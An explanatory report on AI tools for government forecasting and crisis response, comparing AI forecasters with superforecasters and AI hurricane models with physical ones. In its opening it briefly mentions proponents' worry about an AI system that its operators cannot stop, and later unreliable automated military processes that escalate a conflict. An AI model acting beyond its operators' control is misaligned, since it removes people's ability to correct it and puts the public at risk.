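# Near-term AI for government forecasting, decision-making and crisis response

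## The proposals, and the steps from warning to action

Governments have long used computer models to forecast storms, follow epidemics and plan for emergencies. Since 2025, several research groups have argued that governments should also use newer AI systems to forecast events, compare policies, watch for threats and coordinate responses. They mainly mean systems that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The groups hope that officials who see a crisis earlier and understand it better will act while they can still make a difference. Some proponents worry most about crises that AI itself might cause, such as automated cyberattacks or a system that its operators cannot stop.

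Most of the proposals are for decision support tools, software that informs or recommends a decision for which an official remains responsible. *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, describes an imagined case in which a county policymaker has to judge a plan for low-income housing. The software analyzes the housing, health and environment plans together, identifies a further need for transitional housing and flood protection, and ranks other possible sites. Residents object that the estimate leaves out the many domestic workers who live in the area. The software then revises its ranking, and the policymaker makes the decision.

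This division of labour is still uncommon in emergencies. According to *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), institutions rarely use AI openly to make decisions in interconnected crises, because the combination of time pressure, unreliable information and hard moral choices makes a machine difficult to trust. By that reasoning, a supporting role is more plausible, like that of the software that already sorts medical scans so that doctors look first at the ones most likely to show cancer.

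### What Forethought proposes

The fullest version of the proposal is *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle the arrival of far more capable AI. The paper sorts AI applications that could reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse with no recovery, into three groups. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, help people see what is true and what is coming. Coordination tools help parties with different interests reach and keep agreements, for example by negotiating over confidential information or checking compliance with a treaty. Risk-targeted tools address one danger directly, for example by screening DNA orders for pandemic viruses or automating research into AI safety.

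Forethought argues that these tools are worth working on now, even if companies will build the profitable ones anyway. It concedes that nobody is likely to bring an important application forward by decades, but when AI improves quickly, a gain of a few months could mean that a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against. Builders can also start without anyone's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes an agreement. On this basis, Forethought suggests that around 30% of the people who work on existential risk should make such tools a focus.

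*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, draws on the same essay but is less enthusiastic. It recommends the work to perhaps a few hundred people. It gives a fair list of objections: the market may supply the tools without help, better forecasting systems may also make AI better at planning (one of the capabilities the group fears), and people with bad aims can use foresight and negotiation software too. The group answers the last objection with an admitted guess that truly malicious actors are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failure to find a deal. Much of the case that the tools are good on balance depends on that guess.

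In February 2026 the proposals became more concrete. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describe three tools for what the organisation calls strategic awareness.

One proposed system gives forecasts on request. An official types a question in ordinary language, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into several precise questions that future events will settle, looks up comparable past cases to get a starting rate, searches for current information, and returns probabilities with a note on how they might miss what the official meant to ask. The goal is to match the accuracy of superforecasters, people whose measured records are among the best in forecasting tournaments. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, a claim that tournaments can check. It also warns that language models often fail to recognise when a question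 lies outside their experience, and that past cases tend to be least helpful for the most important questions.

Automated scenario planning starts from a situation and a proposed intervention. The software identifies the main actors and has a language model play each of them. Another part of the system, the "game master", judges what each move leads to as the simulation moves forward in time. The software repeats this hundreds of times, then reports common outcomes and the points where events could have gone differently. Human facilitators already run such exercises, but slowly and at some expense. The results are hard to validate because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. A consistent bias in the game master would also affect every simulation, so hundreds of runs might agree and still be wrong. Forethought defends the method on the grounds that scenario planning has always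 served more to stretch people's thinking than to predict.

The remaining design automates open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of public sources. It keeps a database of facts and working hypotheses about organisations and people. When a news story comes in, the system relates it to the database and produces a short report on likely incentives and what the story implies about things not yet public. Forethought admits that the system works worst in serious situations, where officials would most want it, because the parties involved hide information and would learn to reveal it selectively once they knew software was being used to analyse it.

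### Vaintrob's case for early adoption, and the risks she concedes

The sketches assume a government that can use such tools. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) doubts that the US federal government is on course to become one. In her data, which end in 2023, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to concern AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, leaving little for civilian agencies. She blames a shortage of technical staff, complicated procurement, old computer systems and weak incentives for officials to try something new.

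Her most direct reason for adopting early is capacity. AI may create problems that arise too fast and are too technical for a normally competent government to handle, and an agency cannot build up staff, data and training in the week it needs them. Another reason is to protect the standing of democratic institutions. Firms and factions that use AI well will gain money and influence, and a government that cannot follow what its suppliers do will struggle to oversee them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly argues that the state's authority could weaken if AI spreads faster outside government than within it. Support for faster adoption extends beyond people who worry about existential risk. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, also calls for faster federal adoption and likewise attributes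 delays to pay, hiring and procurement rules.

Vaintrob's third reason is that a government that adopts AI slowly now may rush to adopt it later. After a visible failure or a sudden change of priorities, agencies would hurry and skimp on security and testing. By then, AI systems would be more capable, and there would be fewer suppliers, each with more power. Gradual adoption would let officials make their mistakes earlier and on smaller matters.

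She also acknowledges several risks, which she says good preparation can reduce but not remove. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could use them to steer its decisions or access its data. Agencies could deploy unreliable systems where reliability matters most, and she gives the example of automated military processes that escalate a conflict. Reliance on AI could weaken the government's oversight of the companies that sell it. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. She also grants that steady adoption could make officials too comfortable with automation. This is a real problem for her third reason, because the practice that prepares an agency for a crisis may also make it less cautious.

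She prefers measures that serve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff and tidying up data. If government stays slow, she suggests standby teams of outside experts and tools that others prepare in advance. This fallback looks weak because an agency would still have to approve an outside tool, arrange a contract and train users before relying on it, and outside preparation is supposed to avoid those delays.

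Vaintrob notes in parentheses that poor judgement, polarisation, selfish choices and short-sighted incentives also determine how well a government responds, but she expects AI use to matter more and more and does not develop the point. It deserves more weight than she gives it, because if those other factors determine how quickly a government acts, better tools will not speed it up much.

### The five steps, and what the tools reach

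A government responds to a threat in five steps. Someone in government notices that something may be wrong. Officials then assess what it is, how bad it is and how fast it is growing, and decide what to do. They obtain the legal authority to do it, for example through an emergency declaration or a court order, and then act. In practice the steps overlap and governments return to earlier ones, so this sequence is a simplification, but it makes it possible to ask which steps take the most time.

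Forethought's designs fit best with noticing and assessing threats. Automated analysis of public sources and software that watches for new pathogens could bring a threat to an official's attention sooner, and forecasts on request could help officials judge more quickly how serious it is. Scenario planning also applies to deciding, because it compares options. Some of the tools in Forethought's overview of the whole series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), apply to deciding too: automated briefings, software that shows a group where it agrees and disagrees, and automated negotiation. But the 2025 essay warns that coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion or make a bad choice hard to reverse.

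The proposals offer little help with getting legal authority. Vaintrob imagines software that quickly checks whether a proposed law conflicts with existing statutes. This would save lawyers some hours, but a legislature, minister or judge would still have to grant the power. Some proposals would help with taking action, such as software that finds and repairs weaknesses in government networks.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government build three capacities that roughly match the steps used here: situational awareness (noticing and assessing), policy agility (deciding and authority) and incident response (acting). Its remedies are mostly institutional. It recommends protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, contingency plans that allow officials to act faster,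 and regular exercises with industry. Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that a company has kept secret, which no analytical tool could otherwise assess.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a government takes 10 days to respond to a threat. AI tools halve the time it needs to notice the threat and cut the time it needs to assess it by 90%.

| Step | Days without tools | Days with tools |
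|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Assessing | 2 | 0.2 |
| Deciding | 4 | 4 |
| Obtaining legal authority | 2 | 2 |
| Acting | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7.7 |

The value of saving 2.3 days depends on how fast the harm grows. If it doubles every *d* days, then over *t* days it multiplies by 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of 2 days, harm grows 32-fold in 10 days and about 14-fold in 7.7, so the tools cut it by a factor of 2^(2.3/2), or about 2.2. An epidemic can grow at about this rate. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, estimated that infections in Wuhan at first doubled every 2.3 to 3.3 days.

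If the harm instead doubled every 2 hours, a fault or an attack that began on one computer would pass a billion after 30 doublings, or two and a half days, provided there were that many machines to reach. By then the government with the better tools would have finished its assessment but would still be deciding. At this speed, finishing in 7.7 days would be no more useful than finishing in 10. Some computer worms have spread even faster. CAIDA, a centre that measures internet traffic, gives a doubling time of 37 minutes for the Code Red worm, which infected more than 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001, and CAIDA (2003) estimated about 8.5 seconds for the Slammer worm.

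The example also illustrates a binding constraint, which is the factor that limits the speed of a response so much that improving anything else changes little. Even if tools made noticing and assessing instant, the remaining steps would still take 7 days. Halving the time for deciding would alone save 2 days, nearly as much as the tools save.

A proponent has two good replies. The first is that the table fixes the time to decide at 4 days, but officials may take that long because they are unsure of the facts. Initial estimates for Wuhan put the doubling time at 6 to 7 days, which implies roughly a threefold rise over a 10-day response, while the figures from Sanche and colleagues imply a rise of between 8-fold and 20-fold. An official who saw the higher figures might well decide sooner. The second reply is that a good forecast can come before the crisis, which gives a government time to make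 its decisions and arrange its legal powers in advance. Both replies assume that officials who know more will move faster, which is an empirical question.

Measured timings exist for disease outbreaks, and some differ from those in the invented table. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) covers 41 events, whose dates the researchers reconstructed with health officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The target allows 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to notify the authorities and 7 days to complete a set of early actions. The median times were 6, 0 and 8 days, and 27% of events met all three limits. Officials began some response within a day of notification in 80% of events, but completing the early actions took longer. An AI tool might help with the most common obstacle to detection, which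 was that health workers did not suspect the disease, but not with the most common obstacle to response, which was a lack of resources. The countries chose events for which they had records, so the medians may not be typical.

Thailand has since applied the method to 1,435 events. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, report that half met the whole target, with weak coordination among the main obstacles. Thai law requires officials to report certain dangerous diseases, such as Ebola and plague, within 3 hours and investigate them within 12. For these diseases, 99% of responses were on time but only 71% of detections. They also attract more attention and money, so the law may not be the only reason for the fast responses. Still, the pattern is what one would expect where a legislature has settled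 the duty to act beforehand, because detection then becomes the slow step and a tool that speeds it up is much more useful. Neither study separately measures the time spent deciding or obtaining legal authority.

Whether the proposals would work therefore depends on three questions. Are governments slow because they lack information, or because of disagreement, incentives, law and logistics? Where they do lack information, can they get the tools approved and give them to trained staff before a crisis that requires them? If they can, what reliance would that create, given that several agencies may share one model's errors and a private company sets the terms of use?

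## AI forecasters against the best human forecasters

Forecasting on request is the easiest to test of the tools that Forethought sketches, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. An AI forecaster is a system built on a language model that researches a question and gives a probability for a future event. In 2024 and early 2025, teams of these systems mostly lost to expert human forecasters by a clear margin. By the middle of 2026 they had roughly caught up, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. Officials in a crisis will often need answers to harder questions, and even an accurate probability is useful only if it can change what they do.

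### How an AI forecaster works

The first step in forecasting is to make the question precise. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes trying a system from the start-up FutureSearch. He wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project to end colds and other respiratory infections would succeed. Nobody could score a forecast of "success", so he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. That wording was still ambiguous, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10% depending on how she read it.

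The system then looks for a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. For colds, the record includes 50 years of failed vaccine efforts. The forecasting platform Metaculus builds this habit into the standard instructions for the bots it runs as a benchmark. The model has to note how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also reminds it that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, which is sensible advice on a platform where about 70% of yes-or-no questions resolve to No.

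The next step is to search for current evidence, where software has its largest advantage. Within two minutes, FutureSearch's system started three subagents (copies of the model that each take part of the job) and read 16 websites. It finished in five minutes, cost $8, and gave an answer of 7% with 212 cited sources. An agent from Preseen, another start-up, read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files, according to Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the company. The British start-up Mantic gives its system specialised, paywalled datasets.

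A language model may give a different number each time it runs, so developers run it several times, or run several models, and combine the results. Suppose five runs return 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%. The mean is 11.2%, but the median is only 7% because it doesn't depend on how far the highest answer is from the rest. Some developers have models from different companies research separate parts of a question and then debate the answer. More forecasts do not always help. When Metaculus combined the bots in its spring 2026 tournament, groups of the best two to ten performed about equally well, and larger groups did worse as weaker bots were added. A developer can also adjust the combined figure using the system's record, for example by lowering future 80% forecasts if events given an 80% chance have happened only 70% of the time.

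Developers check whether this works by testing the system on past questions while withholding later information. For example, they give it a snapshot of the data from March 2025, ask about an event from that summer, then change the instructions and run it again. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that human forecasters cannot wipe their memories and retry in this way. These backtests can easily overstate how well the system would do on live questions, because a web page edited after the event, or training data from after the cut-off date, can reveal the answer. The evidence that follows comes mostly from questions whose answers nobody knew when the forecasts were made.

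### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's result is their average score over many questions. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

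Because the Brier score squares errors, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding up to certainty gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. But an average Brier score can be interpreted only in light of the questions behind it, because anyone can score almost zero by predicting near-certain events such as sunrises. A fair comparison therefore requires AI and human forecasters to answer the same questions, or some way of correcting for difficulty.

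### The parity finding on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a public benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, continually tests AI systems on new questions about future events. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from data series such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These more often need judgement about a one-off event.

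In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning before producing a final forecast. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary table that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

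The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. For Cassi it reports a *p*-value of 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The *p*-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these results rules out equal accuracy, but a test can also miss a real difference when there is too little data.

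The superforecasters in the comparison gave their forecasts in July 2024 and have not taken part since, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions that the AI systems answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The design favours the humans in one respect, because their score comes from the median forecast of a group, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast.

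Market prices also complicate the comparison, because both sides saw them. For each market question, ForecastBench supplies the probability that the source platform showed ten days before the forecast was due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, compared 527 entries with these prices. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. On the 57 resolved market questions from the human round, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market.

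This matters for governments because many of their questions have no market. Dominus compared paired runs of the institute's own baseline models with and without the market price. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 71. Those models lack the research tools of the leading entries, so Cassi might do far better than they did without a price, but the public comparison does not show whether it would.

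Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI forecaster with the market on US interest rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market. According to its written reasoning for the April 2026 decision, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Such forecasts are still useful to an agency that cannot follow the markets itself, but they fall short of independent judgement.

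### The Metaculus Cup, and a more controlled comparison

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also took second and fifth place, while people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events over about four months, including the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

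The result is striking, and a poor measure of relative skill. Anyone may enter the Cup, and the people who do are not necessarily the best forecasters available. Bots cannot win the prize money, which is $5,000 in all, so a professional has little reason to spend weeks on it. The scoring rewards entrants who are close to the truth for longest. A bot that checks the news day and night gains from that even if its judgement is no better than a person's. (A government might well want this kind of diligence, but it is a different skill.)

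Luck also matters a lot in a contest with only about 50 questions. Two weeks before the end, AI systems held five of the top ten places. If those ten entrants had been equally skilled, bots would have had a 22% chance of taking the first two places (5/10 × 4/9). Rankings are also unstable between seasons. Preseen's AI came third in the spring Cup, but the company missed the top five in the summer, and one of its bots was fortieth part-way through the season. Telling the Future, despite its author's connection to Preseen, treats such wins as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

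Trading profits are even weaker evidence. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that a founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Traders can choose which questions to bet on, while officials have to deal with the ones a crisis raises. Traders who lost their stake also seldom tell reporters about it.

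Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison in its FutureEval programme, in which ten paid experts, the Pro Forecasters, face the best bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring 2026 round. The organisers drew the shared questions at random from those the bots would receive, and 99 of them counted. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without access to the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the AI team by their results on a separate set of questions, so a bot could not join the team through lucky answers on the shared ones. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

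For such a question the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 66%, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.66), or about −9.5. Zero means equal performance, and a negative average means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, brings the series up to date:

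| Season | Bot team's average score | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

This is better evidence than the Cup because the questions, the entrants and the rules for picking teams were set in ways that did not favour whoever was ahead. It also addresses two of Good Judgment's complaints about ForecastBench, since the human forecasts are fresh and the humans work together. The bots improved a lot between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but the change from spring to summer is too small to distinguish from chance. In spring the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

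Humans do better in the individual rankings. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. AI has still progressed faster than Metaculus (2026) projected in February, when it expected AI to overtake the Pros by mid-2027. That projection was for ordinary models with a standard prompt, and developers who build research systems around the models have come close to the Pros sooner.

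### Long-range questions, conditional forecasts and causes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the next few months. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, and those leaned towards the shortest horizons. People's forecasts also become less accurate further ahead. A 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks that humans still do better over several years, although competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. The two AI systems that answered the question about colds gave 7% and 8.8%, close to the human's 5–10%. This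 agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three could be wrong, and no one will know before 2040.

It is also unclear whether superforecasters are more accurate than specialists on the subjects that worry proponents most. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. An AI system that matches superforecasters may therefore be no more accurate than the specialists a health ministry already employs, though it would answer faster and at any hour.

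Officials choosing between policies need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens or a government adopts some policy. Astral Codex Ten reports, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, that the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The models seemed partly to misunderstand the concept. The staff expected gradual improvement and believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters, but would not guess how it compared with a typical intelligent person. This is a second-hand account of informal views, and the institute was still working on a proper benchmark. Building one is slow because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so about nine in ten forecasts about the effects of policies with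 a 10% chance of adoption will never be scored.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead an official who reads it as a claim about cause and effect. In this invented example, half of outbreaks are severe. The government declares an emergency in 90% of severe outbreaks and 10% of mild ones. The table shows the chance of more than 1,000 deaths.

| | Emergency declared | No emergency declared |
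|---|---|---|
| Severe outbreak | 40% | 60% |
| Mild outbreak | 5% | 10% |
| All outbreaks together | 36.5% | 15% |

Declaring an emergency lowers the risk in both severe and mild outbreaks. But a declaration is also a sign that the outbreak is severe, so a forecaster who knows only whether the government will declare an emergency should put the risk at 36.5% if it does and 15% if it does not. An official who mistook the difference between these forecasts for the effect of a declaration would wrongly decide against declaring an emergency.

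The remedy is to ask for separate forecasts at each level of severity, and to do the same for any other factor that influences both the decision and the result. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. No team of people would forecast them all, but software could for a modest fee. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something similar, but reports no known study of how well this works. The method fails if it leaves out a factor that matters.

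The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, to measure skill at causal forecasting. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which nobody can do with a real country. It is unclear whether a system that understands causes in Freeciv also understands them in an epidemic. But researchers may at least be able to use the game to measure how much accuracy a system loses as it goes from ordinary forecasts to conditional and causal ones.

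### Events without precedent and rare disasters

Progress in AI supports Forethought's warning about relying on past cases. Top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated that progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. Astral Codex Ten counts that forecast among the misses. One explanation is that starting from history and adjusting slightly, which works well elsewhere, fails when a technology improves along a steep trend. Another is that forecasters made one mistake that appeared in many questions, because the different abilities of AI tend to improve together. Either way, the usual method has its worst record on AI, which matters for officials who ask forecasters about a crisis caused by AI.

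Telling the system to assume faster progress does not fix this. The institute's staff reported that a model given this instruction raises its numbers on every AI question without working through what faster progress would imply.

Rare disasters raise a separate problem, which would remain even if the forecasters were excellent. Consider a type of disaster that happens in 1% of the cases someone asks about. A forecaster who always answers 1% has an expected Brier score of

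0.01 × (0.01 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0.01 − 0)² = 0.009801 + 0.000099 = 0.0099.

This forecaster cannot tell a dangerous week from a quiet one, yet its score of 0.0099 looks far better than the 0.08 that superforecasters scored on market questions. Suppose a much better system identifies the dangerous tenth of cases, correctly assigns them a 10% probability, and correctly assigns the rest 0%. Officials would then know where to look and could rule out nine cases in ten. But the system's expected score would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, an improvement of only 0.0009.

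A tournament would need about 1,500 independent questions of this kind, about 15 of them ending in disaster, before that improvement stood two standard errors above zero. No government can wait for 15 disasters before it approves a tool. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses penalises a missed warning more heavily. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 230 points worse than one who gave it 10%. But that penalty applies only if the event occurs in the sample, and many of ForecastBench's questions have nearly certain answers. Dominus found that about half of the benchmark's market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

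An average score is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. A buyer would learn more from the system's record on unlikely events that did happen and from the number of false alarms it raised.

### When a better forecast changes a decision

AI forecasts are much quicker and cheaper than human ones, even where they are only equally accurate. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas FutureSearch charges a few dollars and needs about ten minutes. In an emergency, speed and low cost could matter more than a small gain in accuracy, because officials can get a new forecast whenever the facts change. Governments have shown some interest. US intelligence agencies sponsored forecasting tournaments well before language models could take part, and The Straits Times reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, though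 it does not describe the work.

The cost-loss rule gives a simple way to decide what a forecast is worth. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would fully prevent a loss *L*. Taking it costs *C* whatever happens. Going without it costs *L* with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pL*. The precaution is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

If acting costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, the official should act when the probability of the loss is above 10%. If new evidence moves the forecast from 5% to 15%, the official should now act, which saves 15 − 10 = 5 on average. If the forecast moves from 30% to 60%, the official should have acted already, so the larger change doesn't affect this decision.

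The move from 30% to 60% might affect the decision on a stronger precaution that costs 40, because its threshold is 40%. A government with several possible measures, from a public warning to an evacuation, has several thresholds, and precision is useful near each of them. Small disagreements between forecasters also matter near a threshold. If a precaution had a threshold of 8%, the forecasts of 7% and 8.8% in the example about colds would lead to opposite decisions, even though the two systems seemed to agree.

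The rule also depends on how well the precaution works. If it prevents only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 20%, and a forecast of 15% no longer justifies it. How much loss a precaution prevents is a question of cause and effect, the kind of question for which there is the least evidence that AI forecasters do well. An official with an excellent estimate of the probability of a flood could still make a bad decision because of a poor estimate of how much the flood barriers would help. Telling the Future says that a probability for one outcome is hard to use without some account of why it is likely and what would change it, and suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than producing them. AI systems can at least answer follow-up questions, but that does not show that officials make better decisions when they combine the answers with their own judgement.

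For the largest disasters, the probability threshold for acting is very small. If a precaution costs 10 and the loss would be 100,000, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.01%. Forecasters then need to distinguish 0.005% from 0.05%, and no tournament has nearly enough questions to check whether a human or an AI can do so.

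## AI in storm forecasting and disaster operations

Weather forecasters have a steady supply of forecasts that they can check within days, which tournaments on rare disasters lack. The US National Hurricane Center, the federal office that issues official forecasts for Atlantic and eastern Pacific storms, began using AI weather models in June 2025. In October 2026 its staff relied heavily on one of them to warn Florida of a hurricane that the main physical models placed near Louisiana or Mississippi. The AI models are the clearest case of new AI systems already informing emergency decisions, although they are not language models and can predict only the weather.

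### How a learned weather model works

A conventional weather model is a physical simulation. It starts from measurements of the current atmosphere, divides the air into a grid, and solves the equations of motion and heat for every cell, advancing the forecast a few minutes at a time. A five-day forecast requires hundreds of these steps and a very large computer.

A learned model also starts from current conditions, but it uses a neural network instead of the equations. Developers train the network on decades of "reanalysis", a reconstruction of past global weather that combines old observations with a physical model. During training, the network predicts the next state of the atmosphere, often six hours ahead, and software adjusts it to reduce the error. To forecast five days ahead in six-hour steps, the finished model runs 20 times, using each prediction as the input for the next. The National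 Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) explains that each forecast runs much faster because the model has already learned the relationships it needs during training. When NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, introduced an AI version of its global model in December 2025, it said one forecast needs 0.3% of the computing that the conventional model uses.

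Forecasters can use the savings to run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or calculations. Google DeepMind's model makes random changes inside its network to produce a different plausible forecast each time. *New Publication*, a notice from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, identifies this design as Functional Generative Networks. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the model can produce 1,000 scenarios for each storm. If 15% of them brought hurricane-force winds to a town, the standard error of that figure from random sampling alone would be about 1 percentage point, compared with about 5 for 50 runs. Extra runs cannot remove an error that all the runs share, which is also true of Forethought's simulated scenarios.

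Learned models still depend on physical models, which helped build the records used to train them. Learned models are also harder to interpret. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, told KJZZ in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that forecasters don't know why these models get a forecast right or wrong. But the two kinds of model tend to make different mistakes, so forecasters can learn from comparing them.

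### Accuracy in the 2025 season

After each season, the Hurricane Center compares every forecast with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. Track error is the distance between the storm's forecast and actual positions, and intensity error is the difference between its forecast and actual maximum sustained winds. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors for the Atlantic in 2025, converted here from nautical units. All the rows cover the same set of forecasts.

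| Forecast | Track error at 1, 3 and 5 days (km) | Intensity error at 1, 3 and 5 days (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 58, 151, 312 | 17, 27, 38 |
| Google DeepMind | 49, 123, 321 | 17, 27, 41 |
| HCCA, a weighted blend of models | 58, 162, 301 | 17, 33, 39 |
| European physical model | 70, 190, 323 | 27, 55, 65 |
| US global physical model (GFS) | 85, 238, 671 | 24, 48, 60 |
| US regional hurricane model | 84, 198, 334 | 20, 30, 40 |

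DeepMind's model had an average track error at three days 18% below the official forecast's and 35% below the European physical model's. At five days its advantage over both had almost disappeared. On intensity it roughly matched the official forecast and did far better than the global physical models, although the regional hurricane model is a fairer comparison because it was designed for this task.

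Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the Center also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline track forecast uses only the storm's recent movement and what past storms did. Its three-day error was 544 km. Relative to that error, DeepMind's model had a skill of about 77%, the official forecast 72% and the European physical model 65%.

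The Atlantic comparison covers only 103 forecasts at three days and 59 at five. Many of these are for the same storm, made six hours apart, so the sample is effectively smaller. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model did even better on track, with an average four-day error of 105 km against 144 km for the official forecast. It did worse than the official forecast on intensity there, with a three-day error of 24 km/h against 19 km/h.

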